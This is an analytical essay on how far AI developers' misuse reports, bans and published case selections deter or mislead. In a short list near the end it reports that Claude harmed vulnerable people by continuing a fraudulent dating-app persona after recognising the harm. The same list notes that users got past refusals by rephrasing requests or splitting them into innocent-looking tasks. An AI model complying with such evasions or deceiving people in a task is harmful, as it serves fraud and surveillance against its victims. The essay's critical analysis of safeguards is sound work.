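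This pressure could improve misuse reports or reduce their number. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, and a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day of the subpoenas for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety. Developers therefore have a legal reason not to exaggerate their safeguards in misuse reports. But their lawyers may decide that it is safer to publish a vague report or none at all. The EPA's experience suggests a way around this. It gave lighter penalties to companies that reported their own violations, and its inspections gave them reason to fear that it would find the violations anyway.

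## Do banned users stop, return or move elsewhere?

Many banned users return or carry on with other tools. In their recent reports, OpenAI and Anthropic describe several returns but no clear case of someone giving up for fear of another ban. They don't say how common returns are, so the best figures come from a similar problem, websites that sell cyberattacks. In December 2022 police seized 48 of the largest sites, and 25 reopened, typically within a day. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks.

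### Seized websites

A denial-of-service attack sends so much traffic to a website or home internet connection that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, often for $10 to $20 a month. Customers have used them to knock opponents out of online games and to disrupt school exams. Police believe most customers are minors.

Researchers can count many of these attacks by running decoy servers that attackers try to use against their targets, so they can measure the crime itself rather than arrests. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used about five years of this data, along with the attack totals that booters advertise on their own sites, to test whether attacks fell below the usual seasonal pattern after the police acted. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the larger police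 operation that began in 2022.

| Action | Fall in attacks | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police shut individual booters | Significant but short-lived | Attacks recovered |
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closed its booter market in October 2016 | Lasted 13 weeks worldwide | Some users moved to a new forum, which closed in April 2018 |
| The FBI seized 15 web addresses and arrested three operators in December 2018 | About a third, for at least 10 weeks | The structure of the market changed lastingly |
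| Police in several countries seized 49 web addresses in December 2022 | 20% to 40%, for at most about six weeks | 25 of the 48 booters reopened |
| Police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023 | Minimal | All 11 booters reopened |

HackForums closed its market after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. The long fall that followed suggests that a private company can achieve a lot by shutting out a whole trade. But the closure may not have caused all of it, because seven weeks earlier police had arrested two men over vDOS, a large booter whose customer records had leaked.

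*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined the FBI's 2018 operation using different data, the traffic through a large internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction. One booter soon resumed at a new address, and many others were still open.

The booters that reopened after December 2022 mostly chose a web address similar to the old one, and half were back within 19 hours. But Vu and colleagues found that the new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. If the 48 booters had been equally popular, the 25 that reopened would have kept about 5% to 10% of the group's visitors.

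Attacks fell much less than that, even though the police had closed about half of the booters then operating. The two figures aren't directly comparable because some attacks don't come from booters. Still, the gap suggests that many customers moved to booters the police had not closed. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one, so they already knew of alternatives.

The fall was also brief. If attacks drop by 30% for six weeks, the police have prevented about 1.8 weeks' worth, or 3.5% of a year's total. That is still worthwhile, since booters carry out hundreds of thousands of attacks a year.

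All 11 booters that police seized in May 2023 reopened. Nine had already reopened after the first seizure, so police were mostly dealing with the most persistent operators. The repeat offenders that AI developers know about are also unusually persistent, so bans may work better on ordinary misusers than these cases suggest.

Some of the researchers had helped the police by testing and ranking booters before the seizures, so they had little reason to understate the operation's success. This makes their finding of a quick recovery more convincing.

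The operation probably deterred some people. A leading site that listed booters chose to close after the first seizures, 23 of the seized booters never reopened, and forum discussions suggested that users felt less safe. But other customers apparently didn't notice. Months later, one customer's software was still sending hundreds of orders a day to a booter that police had taken down.

### Court cases and search adverts

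Collier and colleagues found that several widely reported court sentences had no consistent effect on attacks. In one of these cases, a British 19-year-old received 24 months for running a booter that customers had reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks.

An advertising campaign did better. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning young people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. Attacks on British targets stayed level for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped.

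Many booter customers wrongly believe they are acting legally, so the adverts gave them new information just when they were thinking of buying. A newspaper story about an offender's sentence mostly reaches other people. The evidence that the adverts worked isn't conclusive, because the researchers could see which country an attack hit but not where the attacker lived, and similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

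Misuse reports are more like the court cases than the adverts, because someone about to misuse a chatbot is unlikely to be reading a misuse report. A warning inside the chatbot would reach that person then, though it would probably work better on a curious teenager than on the managers of a scam compound.

### Bans by a payment company

A police takedown closes a service to all its customers, while an account ban removes only one. PayPal did something closer to a ban in 2017, when it closed accounts linked to booters. The booters' revenue dropped significantly, and they switched to cryptocurrency. The closures didn't end their business but made it harder, since many customers find cryptocurrency less convenient than a card.

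Displacement can even help investigators if they control the place offenders go next. Vu and colleagues recall that when police seized AlphaBay, a darknet market for illegal goods, many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, not knowing that Dutch police were already monitoring its server. AI developers can do something similar on a small scale by warning each other, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the repeat offender in Kenya.

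Booter customers also took little care to hide their location. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies. Many of the operators in Anthropic's September 2026 report used VPNs, false identities or one account after another, so developers may find them harder to keep out.

### Banned users who came back

The best-documented operation to return to OpenAI's tools is "Stop News", a Russian campaign that the company banned and exposed in October 2024. A year later, Nimmo and colleagues reported that new accounts were again writing for the same fake news outlets in Africa and Britain. The operators seem to have been a marketing company, which also used ChatGPT to advertise unlicensed gambling.

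The operation had once used AI-generated pictures unusually often, but it now mostly asked for text, including scripts for short videos and prompts for other companies' video generators. VIGINUM, a French agency that tracks foreign online interference, observed that the use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports.

This is rare evidence that publicity influences misusers, though only in their technique and not their aims. The bans may also have contributed to the change by interrupting the operators' access to ChatGPT's image generator. The campaign was unpopular both before and after the change. By August 2025 its main account on X had 172 followers, and no post had more than four retweets.

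Nimmo and colleagues write that scam centres also very often try to restart after a disruption, and change some of their behaviour to avoid detection. Some asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI writing. After WhatsApp banned one Cambodian operation's investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. They evidently feared that the ban would make victims trust them less, which suggests that being banned from the service where they meet victims can hurt scammers more than losing a writing tool.

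The fastest return in Anthropic's report was by the operator of a platform that gave life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the platform's traffic. The operator regained access within days and was using fresh identities within weeks. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through other companies, and used it to help edit papers from the research that had prompted the investigation.

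After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026. It didn't say how many came before the ban and how many after, so readers can't tell whether the ban reduced the copying.

In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in support of the Awami League, a political party. Anthropic expected the person to try again and built software to recognise the same behaviour. The company can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, which should make it harder to open a new account, but it doesn't report how many returning offenders this has stopped.

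A ban works even less well against someone using a stolen account. One French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only access stolen from Anthropic's customers. If a developer closes a stolen account, the attacker can switch to another, while the customer loses service until the developer restores it.

### Other models and local copies

A banned user can also switch to another developer's model. Nimmo and colleagues give the example of "A2Z", an influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude that involved the same actor. The ban may have driven the actor to Claude, or the actor may have been using both models all along.

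Open-weight models offer a more complete escape, because people can download them and run them on their own computers, where no developer can ban them. OpenAI, Nimmo and colleagues and Anthropic describe a range of operations that used other models or tried to:

| Operation | Other model | When the operators turned to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No Bell", a likely Russian campaign in Africa | Google's Gemini, for images | While using ChatGPT |
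| Chinese-speaking phishing group | DeepSeek, to automate its emails | It researched this while using ChatGPT and may not have gone ahead |
| Chinese dating-app network | Two other models, for suggested replies and images | While using Claude |
| Bangladeshi fake-news producer | Probably another company's image generator | While using Claude, which couldn't make images |
| Chinese developer of software for attacking air defences | A model on the developer's own network | While using Claude |
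| Platform for virologists | More permissive models, for questions that Claude refused | Before the ban, and again after it |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company | Another American company's leading model | After Claude's safeguards hampered it |

Most of these operators were already using or considering another model before they lost access to the first, so bans didn't drive them to it. But a user who already has an alternative can also carry on more easily after a ban. Anthropic told the other AI developers what it had found about the dating-app network so that they could act too.

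OpenAI's February 2026 report gives the most detailed account of an operation that went ahead without its model. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report clearly about the same campaign.

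OpenAI found posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot that matched the progress report, including an unusual hashtag. Hardly anyone saw them. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and the user recorded that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. The refusal didn't stop the campaign or discourage the user from returning to ChatGPT. The platforms' bans probably hurt the campaign more, because they cut it off from its audience.

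The user also wrote that police teams had tried local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, although OpenAI couldn't confirm this. Hundreds of staff worked on such operations, according to the user's reports. An organisation of that size can continue its work without any one American chatbot.

OpenAI might never have learned that the campaign went ahead if it had banned the user in mid-October instead of only refusing the first request. Once developers ban people, they usually can't see what those people do next, so they have to rely on other companies, journalists or luck to find out. After OpenAI banned a Chinese propaganda network it called "Nine—emdash Line", the Philippine news site Philstar found that some of the network's accounts on X were still posting.

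A ban also can't undo work that the model has already done. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design work with Claude, but the system runs on local computers with a local AI model, so the ban didn't affect its use.

### Operations that stopped

Anthropic is most confident about its conventional weapons cases. It writes that banning every account it could link to the weapons developers "shut down the whole operation", but it can check this only on its own service. A group in Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software and had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic banned the group but had evidence that the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline and without Claude.

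Some bans came before an operation had done much harm. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for the surveillance vendor S2T. The system was still in its pilot stage, and Anthropic found no sign that the vendor had used the later stages against real people. The French advertising agency had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic removed the agency before the articles had reached many readers.

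These bans may well have prevented harm by taking away a tool the users relied on. Anthropic doesn't report what the users did afterwards, so its reports don't show whether the effect lasted. Many influence operations fail to attract an audience even when no one intervenes, so a small audience is weak evidence that a ban stopped an operation from growing.

The clearest example of someone giving up involves safeguards rather than a ban. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but Fable's safeguards made the results much less useful, and Zhipu eventually abandoned the attempt. Its staff moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. In Becker's terms, Anthropic had reduced the gain from the offence on one model without changing the penalty, and Zhipu looked for a larger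 gain elsewhere.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the Poipet scammers tried to return.

Operators at a scam centre in Myanmar asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for people caught running online scams, according to Nimmo and colleagues. They were already using ChatGPT for schedules, accounts and dormitory assignments, apparently without much concern that OpenAI might read the conversations. They seem to have worried more about prison than about losing a ChatGPT account, although a single question can't show how most scammers think.

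### The lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen customer credentials shows how misusers may react when they risk losing more than an account. The group it sued, which it calls Storm-2139, had also sold its access to others. Microsoft obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and its lawsuit against unnamed defendants became public in January 2025.

According to Microsoft, the group's members immediately began discussing in their chat channels who the defendants might be and what could happen to them. Some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed those lawyers to blame other people in the group. The four people Microsoft named the following month lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

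The members turned on each other before Microsoft had published any names, so the prospect of exposure alone seems to have alarmed them. An ordinary ban gives members of a group much less reason to betray one another. British police similarly set up fake booter sites to make customers distrust the real ones.

Still, the lawsuit is only limited evidence of deterrence. The group lost its website and faced legal action at the same time, so the panic can't be attributed to publicity alone. Posting the lawyers' personal details looks more like retaliation than remorse. Microsoft is the only source for the members' reaction, and it described their quarrels without establishing whether they stopped misusing AI. A lawsuit also takes far more work than a ban and is of little use against people investigators can't identify.

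### What 832 banned accounts can't measure

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is the largest analysis of banned users in this group of reports. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts from the first six months as medium risk or higher, and 56% of those from the second six months.

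The increase may look like proof that deterrence is failing. But the percentages describe only the mix of accounts that Anthropic caught and chose to analyse. Suppose that in the first half-year it banned 200 low-risk accounts and 100 more dangerous ones, which gives a dangerous share of 33%. Three quite different changes could then raise the share to 56%:

| What changed in the second half-year | Low-risk accounts banned | More dangerous accounts banned | Dangerous share |
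| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publicity scared off 120 low-risk users | 80 | 100 | 56% |
| More dangerous users arrived | 200 | 255 | 56% |
| Anthropic failed to notice 120 low-risk users | 80 | 100 | 56% |

Deterrence worked well on beginners in the first case but failed to deter serious attackers in the second. In the third, the amount of misuse didn't change. Someone who saw only the two percentages couldn't tell these cases apart.

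Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts for malicious hacking and analysed only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. If its investigators collected more detail on dangerous users in the second half-year, the share of dangerous users among the analysed accounts would rise for that reason alone. One hacker who returned five times could also appear in the data as six accounts, and the published summary doesn't separate newcomers from repeat offenders.

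Anthropic instead attributes the increase to AI now letting attackers do more. The least skilled attackers used about 16 hacking techniques on average, not far below the 20 or so used by the most skilled. Attackers also shifted towards work inside networks they had already broken into. Someone who needed help with a phishing email in 2025 might have had Claude search a victim's network in 2026. Their risk score would then have risen even if they feared a ban as much as before.

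Anthropic wrote the analysis to help security teams understand attackers' methods, so none of this is a flaw in it. A study of deterrence would also have to follow users after they were banned, which the analysis doesn't do.

### Return rates

The share of banned users who return doesn't appear in OpenAI's reports of October 2025, February 2026 or July 2026, or in Anthropic's reports of June and September 2026. It can't be calculated from the published cases either, because the companies don't list every ban and a user who comes back makes for a more notable case than one who disappears.

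A developer would also struggle to calculate the return rate accurately, because it can count only the returning users it recognises. Suppose that 60 of every 100 banned users come back. If the developer recognises 15 of them, it will record a return rate of 15%. If better software later helps it recognise 45, the recorded rate will rise to 45%, even though banned users are returning as often as before. Publishing that figure would make the developer seem to be losing control when its detection had improved.

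A low return rate could be equally misleading. Banned users may stay away because they have given up, because they can't get back in, or because they prefer another model. All three cases look the same in the developer's records. Interviews with offenders, forum discussions and information from other developers could help tell them apart, and an experiment that treated similar offenders differently could be more reliable.

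The rate would also leave out how much time and activity each offender lost. Booters that came back within a day had lost most of their visitors, so counting them as returns would understate the effect of the police action. Alibaba, by contrast, may have lost very little when it switched to its second pool of accounts. A developer could record how many days a banned scam crew took to return and how many targets it contacted afterwards. A crew that came back after a week and contacted half as many targets would count as a return, but its ban would have spared some people from being cheated.

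## Are the published cases selective?

The published cases are selective. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". The cases it and OpenAI published in 2026 mostly involve China, Russia and Iran, and some support what the companies want from the US government. But both companies have exposed operations run from countries friendly to the US, and Anthropic has described many failures of its own safeguards. Self-interest probably influences the selection without fully explaining it.

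### The 58 cases of 2026

Anthropic's September report contains 44 cases, and the six reports that OpenAI published between February and October contain 14. These totals count each operation that a developer describes separately as one case, including each of Anthropic's numbered groups, each of its five biological case studies, and each of the seven Chinese companies it accuses of copying Claude. A case is assigned to a country if the developer places the users there or believes they worked for its government or for a company based there, but not if the only link is that they spoke a language such as Russian or French.

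| Country | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 16 | 5 |
| Russia | 5 | 4 |
| Iran | 5 | 1 |
| Cambodia | 0 | 3 |
| Bangladesh, France, Israel and Singapore (one firm), Kenya, Mali, Turkey, UAE, Yemen | 1 each | 0 |
| Several countries, or an exile group | 1 | 1 |
| No country given | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 14 |

The type of harm is the heading under which Anthropic put the case or, for OpenAI, the operation's main purpose.

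| Type of harm | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence operations | 9 | 9 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 0 |
| Copying the developer's model | 7 | 1 |
| Hacking | 6 | 0 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 |
| Biological research | 5 | 0 |
| Scams and fraud | 1 | 3 |
| Suspected recruitment of US officials and analysts | 0 | 1 |

China, Russia and Iran account for 36 of the 58 cases. Neither company placed any offender in the United States, where both are based. China's share falls from 36% to 26% without the eight copying cases. The emphasis on China isn't new. Four of the ten operations in OpenAI's June 2025 report appeared to come from China, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it disrupted at least 10 malicious AI campaigns* (2025).

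The developers' own rules explain some of this pattern. Both companies block users in China and Russia, and Anthropic also blocks users in Iran. People there have to hide their location, which breaks the rules even if they ask for nothing harmful and gives investigators another way to spot them. In two of its biological cases, Anthropic banned researchers working on venoms and toxins because they had used Claude from an unsupported region. They presented much of their work as medical, and Anthropic's safety filter had let most of it through. A scientist doing the same work in Boston would have broken no regional rule and might never have appeared in a published case.

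Investigators also find more where they look harder. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Readers rarely get even a partial total like this to compare with the published cases. Anthropic didn't report a similar search of activity linked to American institutions.

Uneven detection can skew a report even when the developer chooses fairly among the cases it finds. Suppose 100 criminal networks in China and 100 in the US misuse a model. The developer catches 40 of the Chinese networks but 10 of the American ones, and publishes half of each. Readers would see 20 Chinese cases and 5 American ones, and might conclude that Chinese networks committed 80% of the misuse.

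The reports also include little ordinary crime. Only four of the 58 cases mainly involve scams. None involves a private individual planning an attack, although OpenAI had suspended the Tumbler Ridge killer's account eight months before the shooting. Anthropic described six hacking operations in September, while its June analysis covered 832 accounts it had banned for hacking.

The cases also reflect well on Anthropic's newest models. Only one of the 44, Zhipu's attempt at copying, involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. Anthropic credits its safeguards, which is supported by the fact that Zhipu gave up on Fable. But Fable 5 came out during the period the report covers, so people had less time to misuse it than to misuse the older models.

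Readers can't easily check which models people misuse most. Four of Anthropic's 44 entries name a version of Claude, such as Opus 5. OpenAI's February, June and August reports name products, such as ChatGPT and the video generator Sora, but no model versions.

The developer itself was the target in the eight copying cases. It was arguably also the target in a ninth, because OpenAI linked one of the June campaigns to accounts that attacked the company's reputation.

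### Data centres, tariffs and OpenAI's reputation

Hardly anyone saw the posts from the two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI reported on in June 2026, but their subject mattered a great deal to OpenAI. The report is some evidence that developers do not choose cases purely for their importance.

In the campaign OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", users asked ChatGPT for comic strips about rising prices at a power-grid operator's auctions. They took the facts from a real regional newspaper, and apparently fake accounts posted the comics on X beside links to real news stories. In the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping.

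OpenAI put the two campaigns in Category One of the Breakout Scale. The other influence operations it rated in 2026 scored three or higher. But low reach doesn't normally keep a case out of misuse reports. Anthropic also published a Category One case, the Kenyan tweets about electricity prices, and OpenAI's February report covered the campaign against Japan's prime minister, which reached almost nobody.

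OpenAI justified the June report by what the campaigns revealed about Chinese intentions. It wrote that the operators were testing messages opposing AI infrastructure, which it called a foundation of American technological leadership. It compared the campaigns to earlier Chinese ones against Western rare-earth companies, including one in 2022 against a processing plant that the Australian firm Lynas planned in Texas. This is a reasonable argument for an early warning, because a campaign that fails at first may later succeed with better accounts.

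The argument also suits OpenAI, which is trying to build data centres. A politician could cite the report to suggest that local opponents were repeating Chinese propaganda. OpenAI didn't suggest this itself. It called the debate legitimate and acknowledged that people were already concerned about energy prices and the local effects of data centres.

The clearest sign of self-interest is in the second half of the report. The X accounts that spread the false story of a ChatGPT data breach had apparently posted no text written by ChatGPT, so they were attacking OpenAI rather than misusing its models. OpenAI connected them to the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign because they reposted its content and accounts from both groups quoted the same post within a few hours. The connection is plausible, and an independent investigator might have mentioned it too, but OpenAI devoted much of its discussion of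 the campaigns' impact to the attempt to harm its reputation.

A fair test would be a campaign with the opposite message, such as a foreign company posing as Americans who support data centres. OpenAI would pass if it published a separate report warning that outsiders were manipulating the debate. None of its 14 cases from 2026 involves such a campaign, but OpenAI may never have found one, so this doesn't settle whether its published cases are selective.

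### Rivals accused of copying

Public and commercial motives overlap most in the reports on copying, because the developer is the victim and the companies it accuses are its competitors.

The accusations have often accompanied requests for government help or policy arguments. In a memo to Congress, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. In the same memo, it pointed to China's rapidly expanding electricity supply and reported that ChatGPT was growing by about 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it was banning up to tens of thousands of accounts a week for copying and called on Congress to tighten export controls, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

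The US government has made similar accusations. A White House memo accused China of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract the abilities of American models, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA later issued a joint warning about distillation. China's commerce ministry replied on September 9 that the allegations lacked a factual and legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies' support makes the accusations more credible, but the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the developers.

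Some developers have shown more evidence than others. According to Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company identified the copiers from internet addresses, data about their requests and the servers they used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. The accounts Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

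OpenAI was vaguer in September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, begun in early July, to extract "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of how it works through a task. OpenAI attributed part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot AI, another Chinese rival, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

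The reports still contain information the public can use. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. DeepSeek did something similar, and some of the requests it forwarded exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Businesses that send confidential work to these companies would want to know this, though the disclosure may also drive some of them to Anthropic.

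Copying a model can create a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. 新智元 describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained the same basic model on either full reasoning records or summaries and final answers. The version trained on full records generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI therefore has a public-interest reason to protect those records, though it would also want to protect them for commercial reasons.

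The reports on copying give unusually detailed numbers. Anthropic's September report gives a period and a count of exchanges for five of its seven companies, including more than 23 million for Moonshot between May and July. OpenAI's February report mostly refers to "a cluster" or "a set" of banned accounts, even in its fraud cases. Copying is easier to measure because it requires enormous numbers of requests, but a developer that can count 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic did in February, can presumably also count the accounts in a scam ring.

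### Friendly countries and failed safeguards

Developers do not seem to publish only cases that please Washington. OpenAI's May 2024 report covered an influence operation run by STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel. Its operators used AI to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and some of their activity targeted elections in India, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Meta banned the firm and sent it a letter demanding that it stop.

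Anthropic's September 2026 report includes more cases of this kind. It attributes one influence operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a real human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic traced another operation, which sold election manipulation in Malaysia, to a technology company in Istanbul. It also exposed an influence operation run by supporters of an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government.

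These cases disprove the strongest accusation, that developers report only on America's adversaries, but they don't rule out a milder preference for doing so. Developers accused no American company, political campaign or government agency in the 2026 cases, and outsiders can't tell whether the developers found misuse by any.

Anthropic also reports more of its own failures than a company concerned only with its image would:

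- Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese police surveillance programme, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens as targets for "control".
- An Iranian user who made openly malicious requests met refusals nine times out of ten, but got more help by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.
- Claude kept playing its part in a fraudulent dating app even in a few sampled exchanges where its own reasoning had recognised the harm. Some of the people it was deceiving had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.
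- Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour, for a customer of an illicit reseller.

Some of these admissions, though embarrassing, also help Anthropic argue for its preferred policies. Anthropic concludes from the biological cases that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users, whose identity and institution they have checked. That may well be right.

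### The victims that security companies overlook

Cybersecurity companies have reported on hackers for much longer than AI developers have reported on misuse, and researchers have studied what the cybersecurity reports leave out. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) compared commercial reports with those of independent research centres. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports in its sample (13%) discussed a targeted threat to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and human rights groups.

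They attribute the gap to how security companies make money. These companies learn most about attacks on their paying customers, and publish the cases most likely to attract more. A report about a sophisticated attack on a bank or a ministry is better advertising than one about an attack on a small group of exiles who can't afford the company's products. Scholars and officials who rely on these reports may therefore underestimate how often governments hack their critics.

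AI developers don't share this blind spot. They see attackers using their models, so they can discover an attack even if the victim has never heard of the company. At least five of Anthropic's ten surveillance cases involved spying on dissidents, journalists or religious and ethnic minorities. OpenAI described the harassment of the Chinese dissident Li Ying in both its February and June reports.

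Commercial interests may produce a different bias in misuse reports. Exposing Chinese police who monitor Uyghurs fits OpenAI's stated mission of building "democratic AI", and few customers will object. A report about an employer using ChatGPT to spy on its staff might worry other business customers that their own use could be exposed next. Neither company published such a case in 2026. There may have been none serious enough, but if Maschmeyer and colleagues' explanation is right, we would expect a gap here.

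### How totals can mislead

The SEC's experience suggests that counts of bans would need as much scrutiny as individual cases, so even a complete count might not solve the problem of selective publication.

The SEC used to present its yearly number of enforcement actions as evidence of its performance. In *Reporting Agency Performance* (2016), Urska Velikonja found that 23% to 34% of the actions the SEC reported were ones it had already counted. For example, after winning a court order against a broker, the SEC may open a second proceeding to bar the same broker from the industry, and count both.

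Misuse reports raise the same difficulty. Anthropic describes four Russian state-media operations under one case number, three Iranian propaganda operations under another and three Chinese security operations under a third. Counting each operation separately would raise its total from 44 cases to 51 without any additional bans. Nimmo and colleagues counted only networks that OpenAI had both disrupted and reported, so readers can't tell from their total of more than 40 how many others it disrupted. Readers also can't tell whether a network that returned, such as "Stop News", counts once or twice.

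An agency that expects others to judge it by a number may also change its behaviour to improve that number. Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee found that SEC enforcement surged in September, the last month of the agency's financial year, and that the September cases brought smaller fines. Staff probably hurried to finish cases, or settled them for less money, before the yearly count closed.

A developer judged by its number of bans would have an even easier way to improve its score, because it can ban accounts without anyone else's approval. Suppose that in one week it bans 20,000 accounts for copying and 50 run by scammers. Doubling the number of scammers banned would raise the total by only a quarter of one per cent, and hardly anyone would notice if the developer ignored scammers altogether. OpenAI's figure of tens of thousands of bans a week is informative about copying, but it doesn't show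 how hard the company works to stop fraud.

Velikonja could find the SEC's duplicates because the agency publishes its individual actions, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can check those companies' cases for duplicates.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, including whether they publish statistics on enforcing their usage policies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had introduced new questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that every developer became more secretive. They found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

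That last gap limits what anyone could learn from enforcement statistics. A million banned accounts would be 10% of the total for a developer with ten million accounts, but only 0.1% for one with a billion. The researchers also suggested that the large American developers, which scored in the middle, want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead. If so, a developer may publish only enough about misuse to look responsible.

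### Good and bad reasons to leave a case out

Developers can reasonably select cases for novelty, since readers learn little from another phishing email. This criterion explains why routine crime is rare in the reports, but not why they include several very similar cases. Three of Anthropic's Chinese surveillance cases describe officials or contractors who used Claude to turn news and social media posts into briefings on dissidents and religious groups. Anthropic acknowledged that one of these cases displayed no novel capabilities, though it thought the user had built Claude into government work in an unusual way.

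An active investigation is another good reason to wait, because publishing too early could warn suspects and help them destroy evidence. Anthropic first noticed signs of the French advertising agency's fake news network in September 2025 and published the case a year later. An investigation justifies only a delay, so outsiders could test this explanation by checking whether developers eventually publish the cases they held back. But they would need to know that those cases exist.

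Privacy and safety can also justify withholding details. Anthropic concealed the names, institutions and countries in its biological cases because the people involved were working scientists, whom it did not accuse of intending harm. But it named all the Chinese companies it accused of copying Claude. The difference is defensible, since a company can answer an accusation more easily than a scientist living under an authoritarian government can. Privacy can't explain why the published cases include no American offenders, however, because both developers regularly describe people without naming them and could do the same for an American.

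If developers publish few cases about Americans, fear of lawsuits might explain it better than a wish to avoid upsetting customers at home. An American could recognise their own case in a report and sue in an American court, while an official in Beijing or a scammer in Cambodia is unlikely to. American police may also ask a developer to stay silent until a trial is over. All three explanations are speculative.

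The published cases can disprove simple accusations and show what a company emphasises, but not which cases it withheld or why. China accounts for 36% of the 58 published cases, and the reports would be the same whether its share of the serious cases the developers investigated was 36% or 10%. A share of 36% would mean the developers didn't favour Chinese cases when choosing what to publish, while 10% would mean they favoured them heavily.

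## What can outsiders check and use in the published reports?

Outsiders can often confirm that the activity in a misuse report took place, especially when it left public posts or websites behind. They can seldom check how much AI contributed or whether banned users returned, because most of that evidence is available only to the developer. Defenders can still use the reports, although companies often share the most useful details with each other privately.

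### Six claims in one report

A misuse report usually makes several claims, some of them only implied, and each needs different evidence. For example, a developer that announces a ban suggests that it has dealt with the problem, and readers may assume that it would have published any equally serious case.

| Claim | What a reader may be able to check | What the developer or its partners can see |
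| --- | --- | --- |
| The activity happened | Posts, websites and malware that match the description | The user's conversations with the model |
| This actor did it | Language mistakes, company records, shared servers | Login locations, payment details, remarks that reveal an employer |
| AI made this much difference | Very little, unless the developer publishes prompts or code | What the model produced and how often people corrected it |
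| The harm was this large | View counts and statements by named victims | Stolen data and private contact with victims |
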